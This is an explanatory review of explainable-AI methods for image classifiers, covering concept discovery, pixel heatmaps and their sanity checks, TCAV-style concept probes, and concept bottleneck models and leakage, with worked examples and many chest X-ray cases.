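# Discovering the unlabelled concepts an image classifier relies on, compared with pixel attributions and known-concept probes

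## What would it mean to find a factor that nobody labelled?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from pictures labelled by class. The labels do not specify which properties of a picture the network should rely on. Concept discovery is the attempt to find the properties the network does rely on, when nobody has labelled the images for them, and to show them in a form that a person can recognise, such as "dark background" or "enlarged heart". It is a branch of explainable AI, alongside heatmaps that score the pixels of an image and tests for concepts that a person chose in advance.

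*Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) starts with a hospital that wants to use a classifier to read chest X-rays. The classifier returns a high score for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and a low one for infiltration (dense material in the lung). A doctor would want to know what in the image moved those scores. It could be the outline of the lungs, or a tube that a colleague inserted after making the diagnosis. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out that medical devices often accompany disease and are easier to spot than the disease itself.

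In the public collection that Taeb and colleagues used, each X-ray carries 14 yes-or-no labels, one per disease. The labels record diagnoses but not the shape of the heart, the exposure of the film or the patient's posture. Adding labels for these properties is expensive, and someone would first have to guess which ones matter. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) note in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* that one usually cannot know, before a model exists, which concepts it will exploit.

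### Factors, activations and concepts

A common notation, which Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use, splits the classifier into two parts:

f(x) = h(g(x))

Here x is the image. The encoder g is the network up to some inner layer, and its output g(x) is a vector of numbers, called the activations or embedding. The head h is the rest of the network and turns the activations into class scores. In one chest X-ray classifier from *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025), the encoder reduces an image of 512 by 512 pixels to 1,024 numbers, and the head turns these into scores for five conditions. The analyst chooses the layer where the encoder ends. Earlier layers tend to be better at grouping textures and colours, and later ones at grouping objects.

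A factor is a property that varies across images and helps determine how each one looks, such as the size of a heart or the brightness of a background. We can think of an image as the output of a process that takes the values of K factors, z₁ to z_K. Nobody knows this process or the full list of factors for real X-rays. When a programmer writes the process to generate synthetic images, the factors are known, and researchers call them ground-truth factors.

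A concept, unlike a factor, is something that a method returns. The software paper *Interpreto* (2025) defines concepts as "interpretable computational features used by the model". *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) reports a definition from an earlier survey that requires a concept to be both understandable to people and important for the decision. Such definitions assume that people can understand a concept and that the model uses it, which an investigation ought to find out. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) assumes less, defining a concept as any function that gives each image a number between 0 and 1. It seems better to assume similarly little and treat a concept as a method's representation of a factor, though the representation may be poor.

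That representation usually takes one of these forms:

- **A direction in activation space.** The concept is a vector m with as many entries as the activations, and the product m · g(x) measures how strongly image x shows it. Two X-rays that differ only in heart size should then differ mainly along the "heart size" direction.
- **A cluster of image segments.** Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cut images into patches, pass each patch through the network, and group the patches whose activations lie close together. For the class "police van", one group consists of tyres and another of police logos.
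- **A latent variable.** This is an unobserved number that a generative model infers from an image and uses to rebuild it.

### Models that draw images

Latent variables need a model that can produce images, and two designs recur in this literature.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks trained together. An encoder turns an image into a short list of latent variables (strictly, into a range of likely values for each), and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Training penalises poor reconstructions and latent values that stray far from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve. The second penalty encourages nearby values to decode into similar images.

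To find out what a latent variable stands for, researchers change it in small steps, hold the others fixed, and decode each step into an image. This is called a latent traversal. Taeb and colleagues did this with CLAP, a VAE that also classifies, after training it on chest X-rays. In one traversal the outline of the heart changes, and in another the outline of the lungs. The model produced only numbers and images, so the labels "heart shape" and "lung shape" came from people who looked at the traversals.

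A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained together. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator improves by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. Taeb and colleagues concede that VAE images are less sharp than GAN images, which is a drawback when the sign of a disease is faint. A basic GAN, however, cannot take a particular patient's X-ray as input. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applies a method called StylEx to medical images. StylEx adds an encoder so that it can take in a patient's image and redraw it with one property altered. The result is a counterfactual image, an edited version that shows which change would alter the classifier's output.

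### Explaining an existing classifier, or building a readable one

StylEx and the clustering method of Ghorbani and colleagues give post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain an already trained classifier. CLAP is an inherently interpretable classifier, because its prediction is a simple function of concepts that people can inspect.

Explaining an existing classifier and replacing it with an interpretable one both have drawbacks. A hospital that already owns an accurate classifier may not want to replace it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about users in general. But Taeb and colleagues object that when a post-hoc explanation looks absurd to an expert, the expert cannot tell whether the explanation or the classifier is wrong. An interpretable design removes only part of this difficulty. In CLAP, users can inspect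 how the model gets from concepts to diseases, but the step from pixels to concepts is still a neural network. And when a model learns its concepts without labels, users have to work out what the concepts mean, as *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) points out.

The simple function also makes it easy to separate two kinds of importance. With a linear head, as in CLAP, the score for a disease is, apart from a constant,

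w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + w_k z_k(x)

where z_j(x) is the value of concept j in image x and w_j is its weight. The weight is the same for every patient and expresses global importance, over the whole population. The product w_j z_j(x) expresses local importance, for one image. The two can come apart: heart shape may carry a large weight and still add almost nothing to the score of a patient whose value on that variable is close to zero. In CLAP's results "lung shape" weighs more for infiltration than for atelectasis, which makes medical sense, since infiltration is a condition of the lung tissue.

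### Heatmaps, probes and discovery

A pixel attribution scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the output, and the scores are usually shown as a heatmap. A known-concept probe tests whether a network represents or uses a concept that people defined beforehand. The best-known probe is TCAV, by Kim and colleagues. Given pictures of stripes, for example, and a set of random pictures, TCAV finds the direction in activation space that separates the two sets. It then reports the share of zebra images whose "zebra" score would rise with a small step in that direction.

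| | What it needs | What it returns | Which question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attribution | A trained classifier and one image | A score for each pixel or region of that image | Where in this image is the evidence for the output? |
| Known-concept probe (TCAV) | A trained classifier with access to its activations, example images of the concept, random images, and images of the class | One number between 0 and 1 for each pair of concept and class | Does the score for this class respond to the concept that I have named? |
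| Concept discovery | A trained classifier and images without concept labels; or, to build an interpretable classifier, images with class labels only | A set of unnamed concepts, shown as example patches or generated images, often with an importance score for each | Which properties might the classifier be relying on? |

A heatmap that lights up over the heart shows a doctor which region matters, but not whether the classifier relies on the heart's size, shape or brightness. A probe can test for heart size separately, but only if someone thought of it and collected pictures for it. The collection can be small (Kim and colleagues report experiments with 30 images from a search engine), so thinking of the concept is the harder part. Ghorbani and colleagues make this objection to probes, that people may fail to choose the right concepts.

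Unlike a known-concept probe, a discovery method starts without named concepts, and the names come after it has found them. Lee and colleagues stress that somebody still has to label each concept, and some concepts may not fit any label.

In practice, researchers combine these families of methods. Ghorbani and colleagues rank their clusters by TCAV score, and Fel and colleagues draw a separate heatmap for each concept they discover.

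### Unknown to whom?

Papers on concept discovery often promise "previously unknown" concepts. The phrase has at least three meanings, and they call for very different evidence.

A factor can be unlabelled in the data but already known to experts. One of the classifiers that Lang and colleagues examined sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, with no label for the reason. StylEx produced images in which the left side of the heart grows and the "abnormal" score rises with it. Radiologists already know this sign, so finding it helps check that the method works but adds nothing to medicine. CLAP's "heart shape" and "lung shape" factors are also unlabelled only in this sense.

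A classifier can rely on a factor that the people who built it never suspected. In the same study, the exposure of an X-ray affected the "abnormal" score. Another classifier predicts low haemoglobin from photographs of the outer eye. When the generator drew thicker eyeliner, the classifier's score went up, and so did the predicted probability that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the expert panel that reviewed the images suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex. A developer would badly want to know about such factors before putting a classifier to use, even though none of them is a medical discovery.

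Finally, a factor can be new to science, and Lang and colleagues offer some candidates. In a classifier that predicts sex from photographs of the back of the eye, more visible blood vessels behind the retina raised the score for "male". Earlier research had suggested the opposite, and the panel thought that peculiarities of the dataset, such as how short-sightedness was distributed between men and women, might explain the result. Lang and colleagues present such findings as hypotheses for further study, and the method cannot establish more than that, because strange correlations are easy to find. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans, though nobody would infer that avoiding beans changes the knee.

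### In the images, or in the classifier

A discovered concept can match a real factor in the images that the classifier doesn't use. The classifier can also use something that matches no single factor. Police vans stand on asphalt, and Ghorbani and colleagues expect asphalt patches to form a coherent cluster for that class, but asphalt's low importance score indicates that it matters little to the network's prediction. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they looked at.

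The jersey is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of what the classifier is supposed to recognise. Leemann and colleagues describe another case, in which a widely used network mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. The explanation attributed the mistake to darkness, because most training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. Darkness is a real factor of those images, but the classifier is wrong to treat it as evidence of a jack-o'-lantern.

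Identifiability concerns the images, while faithfulness and completeness concern the classifier. A method has identifiability if, under stated assumptions, it provably recovers the ground-truth factors up to their order and scale. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the classifier computes, and *FACE* (2025) calls it an "often under-examined requirement". Completeness is how much of the classifier's performance one can reproduce from the concepts alone. Kůr and colleagues measure the shortfall as the smallest average error that any function of the concepts can achieve in predicting f(x). A complete set of concepts need not explain anything, since anyone can get one by declaring all 1,024 activations to be "concepts".

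An experiment by Sourget and colleagues shows that the two questions need separate tests. They trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They trained and tested one network only on images with a box around the lungs removed. It still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60. So the rest of the image contains one or more factors that correlate with pneumonia in this collection.

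That result does not show what an ordinary classifier does when the lungs are visible. To test this, the researchers took a network trained on whole images and masked parts of the images only at test time. For all five conditions, it did better with the lungs removed than with the lungs alone. This is fairly strong evidence that the network relies on something outside the lungs. However, the masks followed the outline of the lungs closely, so some legitimate signs, such as the heart's size or fluid at the edge of the lung, may have remained in the "no lungs" images. The masked images were also unlike any in the network's training data. And masking does not identify what the network relies on, which could be a tube, a marker on the film or the way the patient was lying.

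## What can a heatmap over pixels show, and what does it leave out?

Masking the lungs gave evidence that a network relied on something elsewhere in the X-ray, but didn't show where. Researchers usually look for the location with a pixel attribution, which produces a heatmap that many papers call a saliency map. Three common methods in this literature are the input gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. All three use gradients, which neural network training software already computes.

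### Three ways to score a pixel

Write S(x) for the score that the network gives to one class, such as "pneumonia", for image x, and x_i for the brightness of pixel i. The **input gradient** is

E_i(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x_i

The gradient at pixel i is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and every other pixel stays the same. To compute it, the software runs the image through the network and then works back from the score to the pixels, layer by layer. The analyst can draw only the size of each gradient, or use two colours for positive and negative.

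A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss evidence that has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network whose score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although setting the input to 0 would lower the score to 0.

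Their remedy is **integrated gradients**. The method compares the image x with a baseline x′, usually a black image. It moves from the baseline to the image in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average for each pixel by the pixel's total change:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In practice 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. The attributions add up to the change in output:

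IG₁(x) + IG₂(x) + … + IG_n(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of a set of concepts. Analysts can also check for this property and use more steps if their attributions do not add up.

Take an image of two pixels and let the score be the smaller of the two values, S(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂). The baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 3), so the score goes from 0 to 1. On the way, the pixels have the values α and 3α. The first is always the smaller, so the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second:

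IG₁ = (1 − 0) × 1 = 1

IG₂ = (3 − 0) × 0 = 0

The attributions sum to 1, as they should. All the credit goes to the first pixel, yet turning the second pixel black would bring the score down to 0. Shapley-Shubik, a method from the economics of cost-sharing, switches the pixels on one at a time, averages over every possible order, and gives each pixel ½. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and concede that the choice between the two answers is "somewhat subjective". But they argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its family that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and derives the method from different sets of axioms.

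**Grad-CAM**, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced, works on regions instead of pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter k in its last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of activations, Aᵏ. Grad-CAM first computes how strongly the class score responds to each grid, averaged over the grid's Z cells, and then adds up the grids with these averages as weights:

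β_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂Aᵏ_ij

Map = ReLU(Σ_k β_k Aᵏ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map shows only regions that count in favour of the class. When stretched to the size of the image, the map typically looks like one or two soft blobs.

### What a map of places cannot express

The two-pixel network can have the same heatmap as a network whose score is just the first pixel, S = x₁. For the image (1, 3), both networks return a score of 1, with input gradient (1, 0) and integrated gradients (1, 0). Turning the second pixel black lowers the first network's score to 0 but leaves the other's at 1. So identical heatmaps can come from networks that would react differently to the same edit. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between input features or the logic the network uses.

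One of their medical examples has a similar problem. They applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. The interiors of the lesions received negative scores and the rims positive ones, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion. But with a black baseline, the sign only shows whether the network's score rises or falls, on average along the path, as a pixel gets brighter. This pattern could come from a network that responds to sharp rims, or from one that responds to spots darker than their surroundings, however blurred the edge. Distinguishing between them would require blurring the rim in one copy of the photograph, lightening the interior in another, and checking which edit changes the grade.

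Some factors have no single location. The exposure of an X-ray, which affected the "abnormal" score in the study by Lang and colleagues, changes pixels across the whole film. The heatmap might be diffuse or might highlight a few sensitive areas, but a doctor would be unlikely to recognise exposure from either. Radiologists judge heart size by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest, so it depends on more than one place. Colour and texture do have a location, but the heatmap shows only where they are, and the viewer has to guess which property mattered.

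A heatmap also does not show how a region would have to change to alter the output. The input gradient gives a direction for each pixel, but following those directions can produce a faint speckle that changes the score without making a change a person would notice, such as a larger heart.

The choice of baseline can also hide pixels that matter. When a pixel has the same value as the baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero, so its attribution is zero too. With a black baseline, the black pixels in a night scene therefore get zero attribution, even if the network mistook a traffic light for a jack-o'-lantern because of the darkness around it.

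### Does the heatmap depend on the network?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* why a heatmap shouldn't be trusted just because it falls neatly on the object. They took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. After each stage they computed the heatmaps again. If a heatmap explains what the network has learned, it should change substantially once the learned weights are gone.

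Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly did. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM. The maps from both methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to zero almost at once. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised them. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients still drew a recognisable digit, which an analyst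 could mistake for a sensible explanation.

Later work disputes what passing or failing the sanity checks means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both the input gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that decided the label, and both maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so Guided Backprop passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) is closer to the original finding, since every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to randomisation.

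The original results partly reversed on chest X-rays. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods by randomising a network trained to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Only Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM passed, and the plain input gradient failed. But the paper used a different criterion, under which a method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than its maps for two different patients. Input gradients tend to be speckled, and two speckled maps are already unlike each other, which may make this criterion hard for them to meet.

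Recent results are more favourable to the standard methods. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised the weights of convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The maps degraded moderately to strongly across methods, including input gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Yet shuffling the input's pixels, which destroys any object in the image, changed most gradient-based maps only slightly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a method called SplitLRP, where passing the randomisation test depends on the measure used. After the last three layers of VGG16, an older network, were randomised, the rank correlation between old and new maps stayed near 1.00, while a measure of structural similarity fell to about 0.5.

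*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, so even a clear pass establishes little. A method that generated random noise from each network's weights would pass, because new weights would give new noise.

### Heatmaps against doctors' outlines

Another test compares the heatmap with an outline of the disease. Arun and colleagues used two public collections, of 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia, and kept a tenth of each for testing. They treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the reference outline or box, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match. For comparison, they also tested networks trained specifically to locate the disease, and a single map, used for every patient, that averaged all the outlines in the training and validation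 images.

| What marks the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap (a smoothed form of integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap (XRAI, which scores whole regions) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| One average outline or box for all patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI significantly beat the average outline, which takes no account of the patient. XRAI also failed the randomisation test on both collections, so its good score may come more from how it divides up a chest X-ray than from what the network learned. The maps also differed between two copies of one network trained separately on pneumothorax, with structural similarity (1 for identical maps) ranging from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method. The copies may have learned to use different evidence, in which case their maps should differ, but the explanation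 a doctor saw would still depend on which copy the hospital had installed.

Researchers compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines on CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, and three others drew a second set to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heatmap methods tested. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the reference was 24% lower than the second group's. The brightest point of its map fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point those radiologists chose. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with complex shapes, with an overlap 76% below the radiologists' for lung lesions. It did better than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

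These scores measure the network and the heatmap method together, and neither chest X-ray study can separate the two. If a network relies on a tube instead of the lung, a faithful heatmap should highlight the tube and get a poor score. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could tell whether a fault lay in the model or in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

Newer comparisons have the same limitation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested eleven applicable methods on ResNet-50, a convolutional network for everyday photographs, and eight scored at least 0.92 out of 1 for locating the object. On several vision transformers, input gradients and integrated gradients fell to between 0.58 and 0.67. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans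 and found that 37 highlighted the correct slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. This was one radiologist's judgement of one network, which the paper used as a baseline for its own design.

### When a heatmap is enough

Still, a heatmap may be the quickest adequate way to identify a finding or a shortcut that sits in one place. Suppose X-rays from one ward carry a marker in the corner and most patients on that ward have pneumonia. A developer would notice the bright corner on the heatmap within seconds, without collecting example images or training another model, and could then cover the marker to see whether the score falls. The two-object pictures in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* support this use, since the maps picked out whichever object decided the label. Similarly, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a text model and found that it treated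 the name "charles" as a sign that a question called for a yes-or-no answer.

The absence of a bright spot is much weaker evidence. In the CheXpert study, the network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly (AUC 0.97), but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map landed on the device in only 36% of cases. The network may have been using something else that tends to appear with such devices, or Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse to trace a thin tube. So a map with no colour on the tube doesn't establish that the classifier ignores it.

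## What can a probe for a known concept test?

A developer who suspects that a chest X-ray classifier relies on tubes can test this instead of guessing from a heatmap. She collects some X-rays with tubes and some without, and checks whether the classifier's score responds to the difference. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) runs this kind of test on an existing classifier.

### TCAV step by step

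1. The analyst collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. Neither set has to come from the classifier's training data.
2. She chooses a layer and runs both sets through the network up to that layer, which gives a vector of activations for each image.
3. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The concept activation vector v has length 1, stands at right angles to this boundary and points towards the concept images.
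4. For each image x of the class she is studying, such as "zebra", she computes how fast the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v. This is the directional derivative D(x) = v · ∇h(g(x)), where ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which D(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, the vector is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the analyst has five zebra images:

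| Image | Gradient of the "zebra" score | D(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5. The score doesn't depend on how large the values are. If the fourth gradient were (0, −5), the average of D would drop from 0.36 to −0.28, but the score would still be 4/5.

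Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two sets of random photographs, so a high score may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless vector. At one layer of a network for everyday photographs, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test rejected it. With 500 repetitions, however, even a tiny effect can pass. An average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.15 gives t = 0.02 / (0.15/√500) ≈ 3, which is statistically significant even though 0.52 is very close to 0.5.

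The choice of layer matters too. If only a linear step separates the layer from the class score, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

To check TCAV scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, and tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. The results indicated that all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, while their reliance on the picture varied for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. Fifty people then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The experiment is good evidence for TCAV, although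 the analysts knew in advance that the picture and the caption were the only candidates.

They also probed a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the network responded fairly strongly to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This is a plausible reason why the network often graded mild cases as moderate.

### Clinical measurements instead of yes or no

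Many medical signs, such as the size of a cell's nucleus, are quantities that a doctor wouldn't naturally sort into "present" and "absent". In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) replace the linear classifier with a linear regression. They measure the property c(x) in each example image and find the vector v for which v · g(x) best predicts it. This vector points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest, and D(x) then works as in TCAV.

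They summarise the results with a score that takes account of size as well as sign:

Br = R² × (mean of D / standard deviation of D)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. Each score is divided by the largest absolute score on the list, so all scores lie between −1 and 1.

In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a network that is about 92% accurate at detecting tumour tissue in small patches of lymph node from breast cancer patients. They fitted the vectors on 300 patches of breast tissue in which people had outlined the nuclei.

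| Property of the nuclei | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Texture: contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Texture: uniformity | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Texture: correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.01 | −1 |

Higher contrast moves the network towards "tumour". This fits the grading system pathologists use, which counts unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. The −1 for correlation means only that correlation had the largest effect of the listed properties. For area, the two scores lead to opposite conclusions about whether larger nuclei count for or against a tumour. D was positive in only about a third of the patches, but its average was positive, presumably because a few large values outweighed many small negative ones.

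### Concepts that no flat boundary can separate

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary in activation space can separate images with the concept from images without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives a simple case where this assumption fails. Suppose a network places zebras, lions, tigers and cows at the four corners of a square, in that order. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate zebras and tigers from lions and cows, because zebras and tigers are at opposite corners. The activations still encode the concept "striped" in two separate clusters.

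To fix this, they describe a concept by a region, which can be curved or consist of several pieces. They find the region with a kernel classifier, which labels a new point by its closeness to the examples. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's medical example uses the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer. They trained a network to predict death from the disease and tested whether its activations separated the five grades that doctors use to estimate how likely the cancer is to spread. For each grade, they trained a classifier on 250 patients with that grade and 250 without, and these classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate on new patients. They conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. This seems generous, since doctors compute the grade from two tumour scores that were among the network's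 inputs. The data were also tables instead of images, and a flat boundary was enough to separate the grades.

TCAR also differs from TCAV in that it estimates the share of a class that has the concept, whereas TCAV measures whether the class score responds to the concept. In a test on heartbeats, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the share of each class that had the concept according to human annotations. The correlation was 0.99 for TCAR and 0.74 for TCAV, but the comparison favours TCAR because this share is what TCAR estimates. TCAR doesn't use gradients, so a network that encoded stripes perfectly but didn't use them to classify images could still get a TCAR of 1 for "zebra".

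### Building the concepts in

TCAV and its variants look for concepts in a network that wasn't trained to represent them, whereas a concept bottleneck model learns them from training images labelled for every concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks with two parts. The first predicts a fixed list of concepts from the image, and the second predicts the final label from those concept scores alone.

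There are three ways to train such a model:

- **Independent:** the second part learns from the true concept values, separately from the first.
- **Sequential:** the first part learns first, and the second then learns from its predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, minimising (error on the label) + λ × (error on the concepts), where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Koh and colleagues tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays. The task was to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, with ten concepts radiologists had recorded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The joint model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, so using the concepts did not reduce accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, the joint model was less accurate, misidentifying 19.9% of birds compared with the ordinary network's 17.5%.

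The bottleneck network also relied less on shortcuts. In one experiment, each bird species had its own kind of background during training, and the researchers reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48%. Several species share a concept such as wing colour, so the concept appears against many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts.

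The design also allows **intervention**. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can overwrite that score, and the second part recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this, without a radiologist, by replacing the predictions for two concepts with the recorded values. The error on the knee X-rays fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model with a very small λ, correcting its concept scores slightly increased the error, so the second part must have been using the scores for something other than the concepts they were named after.

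### Leakage

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more than the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose that the label is "yes" whenever concept 1 or concept 2 is present, and that a model gives concept 1 these scores:

- 0.1 if neither concept is present
- 0.4 if only concept 2 is present
- 0.9 if concept 1 is present

With a cut-off at 0.5, the model is right about concept 1 every time. But whether the score is 0.1 or 0.4 also reveals concept 2, which researchers call leakage, so the second part of the model can predict the label from that score alone.

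*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the label, or about another concept, than the concept's true value does. In the example, if the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the true value of concept 1 carries about 0.31 bits of information about the label. The score carries 0.81 bits, which is enough to determine the label completely.

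In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found leakage in the knee X-rays. They trained bottlenecks with only one concept and compared them with a model that received the concept's true value.

| | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
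| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model did far better with one concept than the true value of that concept allows, so its score for the concept must have carried other information about the knee. The independent model did about as well as the true values allow, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only version that works as intended.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the biopsy concepts. If the image contains some hint of spread, the model may learn to encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also removes that information, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to grade.

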